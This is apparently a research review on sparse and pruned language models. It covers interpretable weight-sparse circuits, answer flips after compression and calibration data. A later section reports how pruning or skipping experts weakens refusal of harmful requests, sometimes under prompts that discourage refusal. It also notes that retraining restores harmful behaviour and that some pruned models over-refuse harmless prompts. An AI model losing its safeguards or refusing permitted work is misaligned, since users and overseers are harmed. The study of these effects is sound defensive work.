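Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. Graphics chips get most of their speed from hardware units that multiply regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered non-zero weights do not fit into such blocks. Training also calculates updates for the weights that are zero, so sparsity saves little computation there.

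Gao and colleagues have not found a way to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. They do not expect weight-sparse models ever to match the most capable models. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for patterns that also occur in larger dense models.

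### Bridges to a dense model

They have also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model together with bridges, which translate activations between the two models before each attention or MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder, which converts them back. During training, the first few blocks of one model may process a text, and a bridge then converts the activations for the remaining blocks of the other. The training aims to make the resulting prediction match the dense model's.

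A researcher can then find a meaningful channel in the sparse model and change the corresponding activations in the dense one. If the channel has activation *a* on the current text and *a′* on a partner text, the change at token *t* is

$$\Delta h_{dense}(t) = \gamma\,\big(a'(t)-a(t)\big)\,b$$

where *b* is the direction that the bridge assigns to the channel, adjusted for scale, and γ sets the strength from 0 to 1.

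Gao and colleagues tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark and changed the channel for the type of mark to match a string that opened with a single one. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. Changing a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The bridges find directions that influence the dense model, but these tests do not extract a circuit from it. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridges only on text related to one important behaviour, such as deception, to reduce the compute needed.

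### Sparse structure in existing models

Other groups have since tried to make existing models sparse without training new ones from scratch. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each weight matrix *W* with the product of two sparse matrices:

$$W \approx AB$$

This creates intermediate units, each reading from a few inputs through *A* and writing to a few outputs through *B*. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and then fine-tuned the non-zero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44 after 20.6 million tokens. A sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights reached 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

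The two models had circuits of similar size on two tasks. On two others, removing the circuits found in the model trained from scratch hardly reduced performance or even improved it, so those circuits were not necessary. But this result is weak evidence against the original circuits, because the model trained from scratch kept about 32% of its weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models, and Yan and colleagues trained it without limits on activations.

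*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) leaves the weights dense and limits which tokens can exchange information. The method trains existing models further with a penalty on every attention link between two tokens, while holding the prediction loss close to its original level. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, only 0.44% of the links remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits in the sparser models had up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. The method works at a much larger scale than OpenAI's, but the heads and MLP blocks in these circuits are still dense inside.

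Another approach is to limit activations instead of weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, of which only eight could be active for each token. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave to its predicted token. The median circuit had 12 neurons. Each circuit explains only one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits have to work on every example of a task. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP to imitate a sparse one, each dense neuron combined the functions of about 150 sparse neurons, which is consistent with the theory of superposition.

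However, ordinary models may be less tangled than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's circuits as sparsely as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into simpler parts. This casts doubt on the need for special features, but it does not show that circuits in dense models are as small as those in weight-sparse ones.

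Deleting weights from a finished model does not seem to have the same effect as sparse training. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) pruned 70% or 90% of the weights in an image classifier and retrained it. Pruning made the clusters in its weights more distinct, by a measure based on Filan and colleagues' n-cut. But the circuits for individual classes were slightly larger than in the original model, where they contained 15% of the nodes on average. Zhang compared circuits that matched their models' decisions equally well, and limited the amplification from normalisation that Drori found. The pruned circuits had fewer weights only because pruning removed weights everywhere. The timing of the sparsity may not be the only reason for the different result, because an image classifier differs from a model of Python code and even the 90% pruned version was far denser than OpenAI's sparsest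 models.

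## How a pruned model's answers depart from its parent's

Counting decision flips, the inputs on which a parent and its sub-model give different answers, shows how far the sub-model has moved from its parent. Accuracy can't show this, because two models with the same accuracy can fail on different inputs. Suppose each model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on different questions, they disagree on 40, because each model alone is right on 20. If they give the same wrong answers to the same 20 questions, they never disagree.

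### Images that pruned classifiers get wrong

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such differences in image classifiers. They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 at each of several pruning levels. An image counted as affected if the most common label among the pruned networks differed from the most common label among the unpruned ones. A class counted as affected if its accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy did. Pruning took place during training, so the comparison is between groups of networks, not between individual parents and their sub-models. The results for ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images, were:

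| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Some classes gained, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. The counts for light pruning are less informative because about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass the test by chance at the 5% significance level. Rounding to 16 bits should change almost nothing, so the roughly 2,000 images on which the answers differed probably reflect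 random differences between groups of networks.

The images whose answers changed after pruning were already hard to classify, and many had no clear right answer. An unpruned network classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues had 85 people examine 1,230 images, some affected by pruning and some not. Of the affected images, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required telling similar classes apart, compared with 9% of the others. A fifth of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label.

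Other changes affect groups that are rare in the training data. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) describes networks that judge whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair. Among subgroups defined by sex and age, pruning 95% of the weights raised the error rate by 8% in one and by 49% in another. *Compress and Compare* (2024) repeats the test and again finds the greatest harm in underrepresented groups, which in this dataset include men and older people. A small group contributes few test images, so extra errors on it barely affect the average error rate.

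### Why gains and losses cancel

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found the same effect in language models. They counted as flips only answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. As they removed the last layers of Llama-2-13B one by one, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU barely changed at first, while the number of flips rose almost linearly. Pruning with Wanda, which deletes the individual weights with the smallest product of size and typical input, had a similar effect.

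Surprisingly, about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. On a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a wrong answer that changes has only about one chance in three of becoming right. The totals stay close because wrong answers change more often, as they tend to have a smaller margin, the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best options. In Llama-2-70B the margin averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. When Dutta and colleagues rounded the weights to 4 bits, 13.2% of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. The same reasoning should apply to small changes made by pruning rather than rounding.

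### From divergence to flips

Engineers often report how far a compressed model has moved as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a parent that gives probability *p* to each possible answer and a sub-model that gives *q*, it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose the parent gives two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, and the sub-model gives them 0.45 and 0.55. The divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.55) = 0.1726 − 0.1274 = 0.0452. The next table adds a second question, along with total variation, which is simply the amount of probability that moves from one answer to the other:

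| | Parent | Sub-model | KL divergence | Total variation | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 0.045 | 0.15 | Yes |
| Question 2 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.79 / 0.21 | 0.043 | 0.11 | No |

The divergences are almost equal, but only the first answer flips. The parent's margin was 0.20 on the first question and 0.80 on the second. An answer can flip only if the total variation is at least half the margin, so the second would have needed a total variation of at least 0.40.

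Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how divergence relates to flips over long texts. A flip is a position where the parent and an altered version, given the same text, have different most probable next tokens. The study used 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion weights and five text collections, combined into 54 model-collection pairs. Felicio made 802 altered versions of the models, of which 211 were pruned by deleting individual weights or whole layers. Most of the others had rounded weights or rounded cached values, and 73 had random noise added to their weights.

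For each pair of a model and a text collection, the results lay close to a single curve:

$$\text{flip rate} \approx \kappa\,\sqrt{D_{KL}}$$

The two-answer example shows why the number of flips grows roughly as the square root of the divergence. If the sub-model moves from 0.60 to 0.55, the divergence is 0.005, and if it moves twice as far, to 0.50, the divergence is 0.020. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the divergence, but it only about doubles the number of flips, because an answer flips when the change exceeds its margin, and about twice as many margins are small enough. The relation held up to a divergence of about 0.25, beyond which the square root underestimates the number of flips.

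The factor κ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across the 54 pairs, so a divergence of 0.04 could mean that between 2.6% and 11% of tokens changed. κ varies mainly because the reported divergence is an average over tokens. In solutions to school mathematics problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so the same average produces fewer flips than in ordinary prose. Total variation avoids this problem. The flip rate was typically 1.05 times the total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of versions. When Felicio compared versions of different models on different texts, the version with the lower KL divergence had more flips in 11% of cases, while the version with the lower total variation had more flips in only 1%.

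At equal divergence, pruning and rounding caused almost the same number of flips. Only layer removal differed significantly, with about 5% fewer. This did not hold on Python programs, which Felicio had set aside for a later test. There, deleting half the weights with Wanda caused 12% more flips than the shared curve predicted. SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate, caused 21% more. Total variation again predicted flips better than divergence did.

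A flip rate doesn't show whether the flips raised or lowered accuracy. Felicio compared two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B that had the same divergence on school mathematics and nearly the same flip rate. The version pruned by deleting the smallest weights had lost 33.3 points of accuracy, while the version pruned with Wanda had gained 4.8.

### Layers, neurons and heads in a small decision model

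Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, compared kinds of compression on Laya, a model with 421 million weights. It reads a text, a question and a list of options, and gives each option a probability. They counted flips on 1,221 items like those in its training data and on 800 questions from public tests, which were unfamiliar in both subject and format. None of these versions had any retraining:

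| Change to the model | Flips on familiar items | Flips on unfamiliar items |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Last 4 of 28 layers deleted | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| Last 8 layers deleted | 2.5% | 24.2% |
| 30% of individual weights deleted | 7.4% | 29.4% |
| 10% of MLP neurons deleted | 17.4% | 51.5% |
| 4 of 16 heads per layer deleted | 27.6% | 56.8% |

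Deleting neurons and heads did by far the most damage, though Khan and Tiwari chose them by weight size alone, without calibration data. At a file size of 600 mebibytes, the best rounded version changed 1.5% of all decisions, and the best version with deleted layers changed 11.9%.

Much of the gap between the two columns comes from how close the parent's top two choices were. On 59% of the unfamiliar items, its first choice was less than 2.7 times as likely as its second, compared with 4% of the familiar items. Deleting eight layers changed the answers to 194 of the 800 unfamiliar items. Of these, 53 went from right to wrong, 57 from wrong to right and 84 from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy rose by half a percentage point while almost a quarter of the answers changed. The parent was right on only 37% of the unfamiliar items, so many of its original answers were little better than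 guesses.

After layer deletion, too, total variation stopped tracking flips. With six layers deleted, total variation on the synthetic items averaged 44%, but under 1% of decisions changed. The model still ranked the options similarly but gave them nearly equal probabilities. Its confidence was off by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with 6 for the parent. Khan and Tiwari reduced this error to 3.6 points by rescaling all the model's scores by one factor, which they fitted to the parent's probabilities without labelled data. Felicio's finding for layer removal rests on only 24 versions, so total variation may be a poor guide to flips when pruning changes the overall scale of a model's scores.

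Pruning can raise a model's accuracy while making its confidence less reliable. In one test in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), removing one attention layer raised accuracy from 68.9% to 79.0% but also raised the average error in confidence from 10.5 to 21.3 points. A product that uses the model's confidence to decide which cases to send to a person needs a new threshold after such a change.

### What the calibration data preserves

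Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, deleted 60% of the weights in Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT and varied only the calibration data, about 262,000 tokens each time. The table gives the percentage of the parent's score that survived:

| Calibration data | General text and trivia | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
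| Mathematics | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1 | 84.0 | 59.8 | 21.8 |
| Equal mixture of all four | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

With SparseGPT, the choice of calibration data hardly affected common-sense performance, but using web text, a common default, eliminated the model's ability to program. No single source preserved every ability. An equal mixture of the sources had the best average score, and its lead over web text grew from 5 points with 30% of the weights deleted to 19 points with 60% deleted. The choice mattered much less with Wanda, perhaps because SparseGPT also uses the calibration data to adjust the surviving weights.

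Narrow calibration data can harm neighbouring skills. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) reports that calibrating a reasoning model on mathematics preserved more of its mathematical ability than calibrating it on general text did, but left it 2.2 points worse at graduate-level science. The best calibration data was reasoning that the model had written itself.

Pruning also harms some languages more than others. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used Wanda with English calibration data to delete half the weights in Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on questions that the model had to answer in its own words fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Calibrating on a mixture of nine languages reduced the damage.

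### Failures that appear only when the model writes

Wen and colleagues also gave the pruned model each question in two formats, open-ended and multiple choice, to find out whether it had lost the answer or merely stopped giving it. They kept only questions the parent had answered correctly in both. For 39% of these questions in Swahili, the pruned model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from a list. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali.

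In such cases the first token of the right answer typically ranked third or fourth among the model's predictions. For example, the parent dated the discovery of the Azores to "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century" but still chose the right date from a list. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the loss in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Smaller Qwen models also lost the ability to pick the answer from a list, so pruning seems to have damaged them more deeply.

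Pruned reasoning models may also never finish an answer, as happened when Martin and colleagues pruned a translator out of GPT-OSS-20B. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned a 7-billion-weight reasoning model and tested it on mathematics problems that its parent had solved. When they raised the share of deleted weights from 50% to 60%, wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%, but runs that never ended rose from 3.8% to 16.8%. In a wider test, about 41% of the endless runs contained the right answer, typically an eighth of the way through, after which the model kept rechecking and repeating itself. Allowing four times as much text hardly improved accuracy on competition problems.

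A comparison on identical text would miss this failure. Nguyen and colleagues ran the model with 60% of its weights deleted on its parent's solutions, and it assigned a probability above 0.92 to stopping where the parent had stopped. When the pruned model continues from its own text, it is more likely than its parent to fall into a loop before it reaches a point where it would stop. Felicio's flip rates come from identical text, so they can't show how early flips lead to later ones.

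### Recovery training restores accuracy but not always the same answers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed two of the 16 layers in Llama-3.2-1B. The pruned model could no longer call software tools correctly, and it kept 7% of the parent's score in mathematics and 43% in following instructions. It kept 76% of the parent's score on a knowledge test, but this was no better than guessing, because the parent had scored only 32% and guessing gives 25%.

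Recovery training on a million tokens raised the average share of the parent's scores retained across six abilities from about a third to 83%. In three of the four models tested, training only the last three layers recovered less than training small adapters in every layer. Mathematical ability recovered slowly. When Dhoka and colleagues counted the tokens used to plan a data mixture, longer training on an even mixture did at least as well as training on the carefully planned one.

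The best data for recovery may differ from the best data for choosing what to delete. *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps* (2026) reports that target-domain data helped most with the choice, while general or mixed data gave better recovery, even within that domain. Recovery gains averaged only about one percentage point.

Retraining can also make the choice of which components to remove nearly irrelevant, as it did when Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama at random. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports that with a quarter of the layers removed, retrained models did about equally well however the layers were chosen, even at random. The choice mattered more with half removed. The best method then scored 42.2 and random removal scored 20.5, on a scale where guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

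These studies measure recovered scores, but Khan and Tiwari also counted flips, the decisions that differ from the parent's, after retraining. In the version of Laya with 12 layers deleted, training it to imitate the parent cut flips on familiar items from 44.0% to 8.6% and brought accuracy back almost to the parent's level, but 45% of decisions on unfamiliar items still differed. In the version with eight layers deleted, retraining improved accuracy but made the answers less like the parent's. The same imitation training raised accuracy from 87.6% to 88.5% and flips from 2.5% to 5.8%. Training on the correct labels raised accuracy further, to 89.6%, and flips to 7.0%.

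### Predicting flips before deployment

Margins in the parent alone can help predict which answers pruning will flip. Khan and Tiwari paired items that flipped with items that didn't. The flipped item had the smaller margin in the parent in 91% of pairs when they deleted eight layers and in 72% when they deleted a quarter of the heads, while chance would give 50%.

The number of flips is harder to predict. Khan and Tiwari measured how margins changed on half of the items and used this to estimate the flip rate on the other half. For rounded weights, the estimate was typically within 1.3 percentage points of the actual rate. For the eight-layer cut, the estimate was 11.6% but the actual rate was 2.4%. Results from one model also may not apply to another. Deleting six layers changed 3.7% of all decisions in Laya but 21.4% in a similar model built on a different network.

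An engineer therefore has to run the parent and the sub-model on the same inputs, preferably ones from the intended use, and count the answers that change. Running the parent twice first shows how many answers change without any pruning. In Laya's case none of 2,294 did, even with the items in a different order. If no answers change on 300 randomly chosen inputs, the true rate of change is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce no changes in 300 tries only about 5% of the time. But a language or group that makes up 2% of users would supply only about six of those inputs, and six unchanged answers can't rule out a rate of 39%, so rare groups need their own samples. For anything longer than a choice from a list, the engineer also has to have both models write complete answers and record whether each answer finishes.

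## What a separated model keeps of its parent's safety training and corrections

Before releasing a language model, companies usually train it to refuse dangerous requests and try to reduce false or prejudiced answers. Most tests of pruned models measure knowledge and skill, so they can miss damage to this safety training. For example, if a pruned model answers a dangerous request that its parent refused, that is a decision flip, but it doesn't lower the model's mathematics score.

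### Refusal after ordinary pruning

Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models. They tested each model before and after pruning with 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones. The unpruned models refused 66–97% of the unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused 29–51%.

The effect of retraining on refusals depended on the training data. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. After pruning and retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The average share of correct responses (refusing unsafe prompts and answering harmless ones) hardly changed, from (97 + 49) / 2 = 73% to (50 + 94) / 2 = 72%, although the model now answered half of the unsafe prompts. When the mixture included safety examples written by the unpruned model, the pruned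 model copied its parent's excessive caution and again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Dhoka and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful.

The damage also depends on how engineers choose which weights to delete. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, deleted half the weights in two of Meta's chat models and gave each version 100 harmful requests. Llama-2-7B answered 16 before pruning, 60 after the smallest weights were deleted, and 17 after pruning with Wanda, which uses sample inputs (calibration data) to help choose the weights. Llama-3-8B answered one before pruning. After pruning with Wanda, it answered four when the calibration data consisted of ordinary instructions, and one when the data consisted of harmful requests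 with refusals.

Chhabra and Khalili counted every response without a refusal phrase as an answer, so some of the 60 may be nonsense. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates nonsense from real answers. The behaviour of LLaVA, a model that handles images and text, changed sharply as the share of deleted weights rose from 30% to 50%. At 50%, the model complied with fewer harmful requests, mainly because more of its output was incoherent, so a test that counts only harmful answers would show an improvement.

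In MoE models, engineers can also save time by running fewer experts for each token while keeping all of them in memory. This shows how refusal depends on the experts, although it doesn't extract a sub-model. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) kept about two-thirds of the experts the router normally selects. On plainly worded harmful requests, the share of harmful answers changed by less than five percentage points in each of seven models. With a prompt that discouraged refusal, it rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 24.2% to 33.7% in OLMoE and from 43.6% to 50.2% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Accuracy on MMLU fell by less than two points in all three. Human annotators, who counted only clearly harmful answers, found a smaller rise of 13.6 points in Qwen1.5-MoE. With the same prompt, the share of harmful answers fell by 5.3 points in Moonlight and 4.2 points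 in Qwen3-30B.

All three affected models leave the remaining router weights unchanged when an expert drops out. If four experts have weights of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, dropping the last one lowers the total from 0.7 to 0.6, so the experts together contribute less to the residual stream. Every model of this type that Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested gave more harmful answers at some level of reduction. Of the four models that rescale the weights, only Qwen3-30B gave more harmful answers, and only when so few experts ran that its accuracy collapsed.

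### Bias and truthfulness

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, used 12,148 questions that leave out the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might mention an old man and a young man and ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is always that nobody can tell. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed a stereotype, before and after pruning with Wanda:

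| Model | Unpruned | 50% of weights deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.5 | 6.5 | 33.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 51.9 | 40.5 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9 | 14.4 | 38.1 |

In Mistral-7B, deleting half the weights nearly doubled the share of stereotyped answers, while perplexity, the model's uncertainty about the next token, rose by only 3.5%. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that pruning methods that preserve fluency are especially risky because they hide the increase in bias. The Mistral result supports this, but the other two models showed no such increase with half their weights deleted. With 70% deleted, the shares of stereotyped answers are close to the 33% expected from random guessing, so they may reflect a lost ability to notice missing information more than new prejudice.

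Pruning can also make a model look fairer. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, used Wanda to delete two of every four weights in Llama-3.1-8B. Its fairness score doubled from 36.0% to 72.0%, but its score on ethical judgement fell from 81.3% to 59.6% and its robustness to altered inputs from 71.6% to 47.3%. Because these other scores fell so far, the fairness gain may only mean that the model expresses fewer preferences of any kind. Rounding weights was safer than pruning. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding the weights to 4 bits changed the average of the four trustworthiness scores by less than half a point, while pruning lowered it by 1.0 to 3.6 points.

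The pruning criterion itself can take bias into account. *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026) reports fewer unsafe responses than with standard SparseGPT in three families of models.

Goel, Maheshwari and Chakraborty (2026), in *It Takes a MAESTRO To Prune Bad Experts*, deleted a quarter or half of the experts in two MoE models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, then retrained the attention layers. They combined tests of truthfulness, gender bias and moral judgement into one score, which fell by at most 2.8 points when they chose the experts with REAP or their own method, MAESTRO. But the score fell only from 58.2 to 57.8 when they deleted a random half of GPT-OSS's experts, even though accuracy on science and medical questions fell from 56.8% to 44.8%. The score is therefore weak evidence that safety training survived, and none of the tests measures refusal. *RAZOR* (2026), which presents another way to prune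 experts, warns that safety-related responses can change even when average task scores hold up. It adds that a pruned model that agrees with its parent may still be unsafe, because the parent may have been unsafe.

### Pruning to make a model safer

Some researchers choose which weights to delete so that the model becomes safer. *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat resisted 91.6% of harmful requests with half its weights removed. The unpruned model resisted 90.2% with safety instructions in the prompt. The same method raised the rate for Vicuna-7B to only 6.3%. Pruning may be able to strengthen a model's existing tendency to refuse but not create one.

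In April 2026, two groups tried to delete the weights behind unsafe answers. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, compared how strongly each weight contributes to a model's own unsafe and safe responses, much as Pochinkov and Schoots compared neurons on code and other text. They deleted about 3% of the weights in small steps and recalculated the scores after each step:

| Model | Unsafe answers | Harmless prompts refused | Answer quality, out of 10 |
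|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |

Unsafe answers became rare, but the smallest model refused twice as many harmless prompts as before, and all three models gave worse answers. The search had to be gradual, because when Si and colleagues deleted 3% of Mistral-7B evenly in one pass, its quality score fell to 2.70.

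Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed far fewer deletions. They looked for weights that support harmful answers, spared those that also matter for ordinary tasks, and deleted 0.0005–0.001% of the total, or about 40,000 to 80,000 of Llama-3.1-8B's eight billion weights. Harmful answers fell sharply, and most other abilities changed little. The largest loss was in following instructions, partly because the model became too cautious, for example by refusing more harmless questions about money.

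Removing weights chosen using only requests for malware also reduced hate speech and other kinds of harm, so different harmful answers seem to rely on shared weights. The same method could not isolate factual knowledge. The separation was clearer in models with safety training than in their base versions, and it emerged gradually across saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from successive stages of training. Safety training therefore seems to have created the separation, though later stages of training also differ from earlier ones in other ways.

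These weights are necessary for many harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only them collapses. Deleting them leaves the knowledge in place. The pruned models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the unwanted behaviour. GRAM, by contrast, is designed to keep the knowledge out of the core.

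### Spreading safety behaviour over more neurons

Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's neurons, which makes it fragile, but the evidence is mixed. In the pruned LLaVA model, removing 30 components that seemed critical for safety left the rate of genuine refusals at 32.5%, compared with 32.6% after removing random components.

*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, November 2026) describes a method meant to make refusal depend on more of the network. The method identifies the neurons that matter most for safety and switches them off in stages while training the rest of the model to behave safely without them. It switches all the neurons back on at the end, so the pruning doesn't make the final model smaller.

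The training uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss, known as direct preference optimisation, is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_{ref}(y_c)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_{ref}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability the model gives an answer, and π with the subscript *ref* is the probability a frozen reference model gives it. The preferred answer is *y* with subscript *c*, and the rejected answer is *y* with subscript *r*. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the preference. Suppose β is 1. When the two models agree, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22.

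Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested how well four models with 2 to 8 billion weights resisted deliberate tampering after training combined with switching off selected neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, this method lowered the score for harmful answers after tampering from 0.71 to 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same training lowered the score only to 0.52 with no neurons switched off and to 0.50 with random neurons switched off, so the choice of neurons mattered. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, rose by 9 to 14 points across the four models. Refusal of harmless prompts rose from 2% to 4% in Gemma and stayed the same or fell in the others.

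Because tampering has become harder, they infer that safety behaviour has spread, but they do not measure the spread directly. If they are right, such a model might also keep more of its safety behaviour when an engineer prunes it for ordinary reasons, though their experiments don't test this.

### Corrections that reach some copies and not others

Developers often correct a model after release, for example when users find a dangerous request that it answers. Whether the correction reaches a sub-model depends on where the sub-model's weights are stored. This is an inference from how the files work, not an experimental result.

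An extracted sub-model is stored in its own file, so later corrections to the parent don't change it. If the developer corrects the parent by raising one of its weights from 2.0 to 2.5, the matching weight in a sub-model extracted earlier is unaffected. The sub-model's owner can extract a new one from the corrected parent and repeat the recovery training. Adding 0.5 to the old sub-model's weight would be quicker, but it might not have the intended effect, because recovery training may already have changed that weight and those around it. The correction may also depend on components that the sub-model lacks.

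Faults can also pass into a copy through recovery training. The pruned Qwen model learned to refuse harmless prompts by training on examples that its parent had generated. If a developer later fixed this fault in the parent, the copy would keep it until someone retrained the copy on new examples.

Nested models are easier to update. NVIDIA has retrained all three sizes of Star Elastic in a single run, so a correction to a shared weight reaches every size that uses it. A correction to the outer weights reaches only the larger sizes, and the developer still has to test each size because a change that helps one can harm another. Once a user saves the smallest model as a separate file, it receives no further updates. In EMO, a retrained group of experts has been put back into the full model, but this updates the parent, not the separated part.

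Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that most of the loss of refusal arose while the model processed the prompt and produced its first few tokens. Their software, SafeStart, corrects for this by running the usual number of experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, and fewer after that. With the prompt that discouraged refusal, the rise in harmful answers fell from 18.4 points to −0.6 in Qwen1.5-MoE, from 9.5 to 1.3 in OLMoE and from 6.6 to 0.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. SafeStart gave less protection against some other prompts. It kept at least 85% of the gain in generation speed when the model handled 8 or 32 requests at once. An operator can install it without changing any weights, but it needs all the weights to be present, so it could not restore experts deleted from a sub-model.

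### Identifying a pruned model's parent

Anyone who wants to trace a fault back to the parent, or warn the owners of its copies, has to know which models came from it. The owner of a copy may leave out this information or get it wrong. One simple test treats the weights of two models as long lists, *u* and *v*, and measures their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

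If the parent's weights are 3, −2, 1 and 1, and pruning sets the two smallest to zero, the cosine similarity between the original and pruned weights is 13 / (√15 × √13) ≈ 0.93. Two long lists of unrelated weights would typically score close to zero. Structured pruning makes the test harder because it shortens the lists, so the tester first has to match the surviving neurons to those in the parent. Retraining moves the weights further from the parent's. But if the surviving experts stay frozen during recovery training, as in Goel and colleagues' experiments, a direct comparison should find exact copies.

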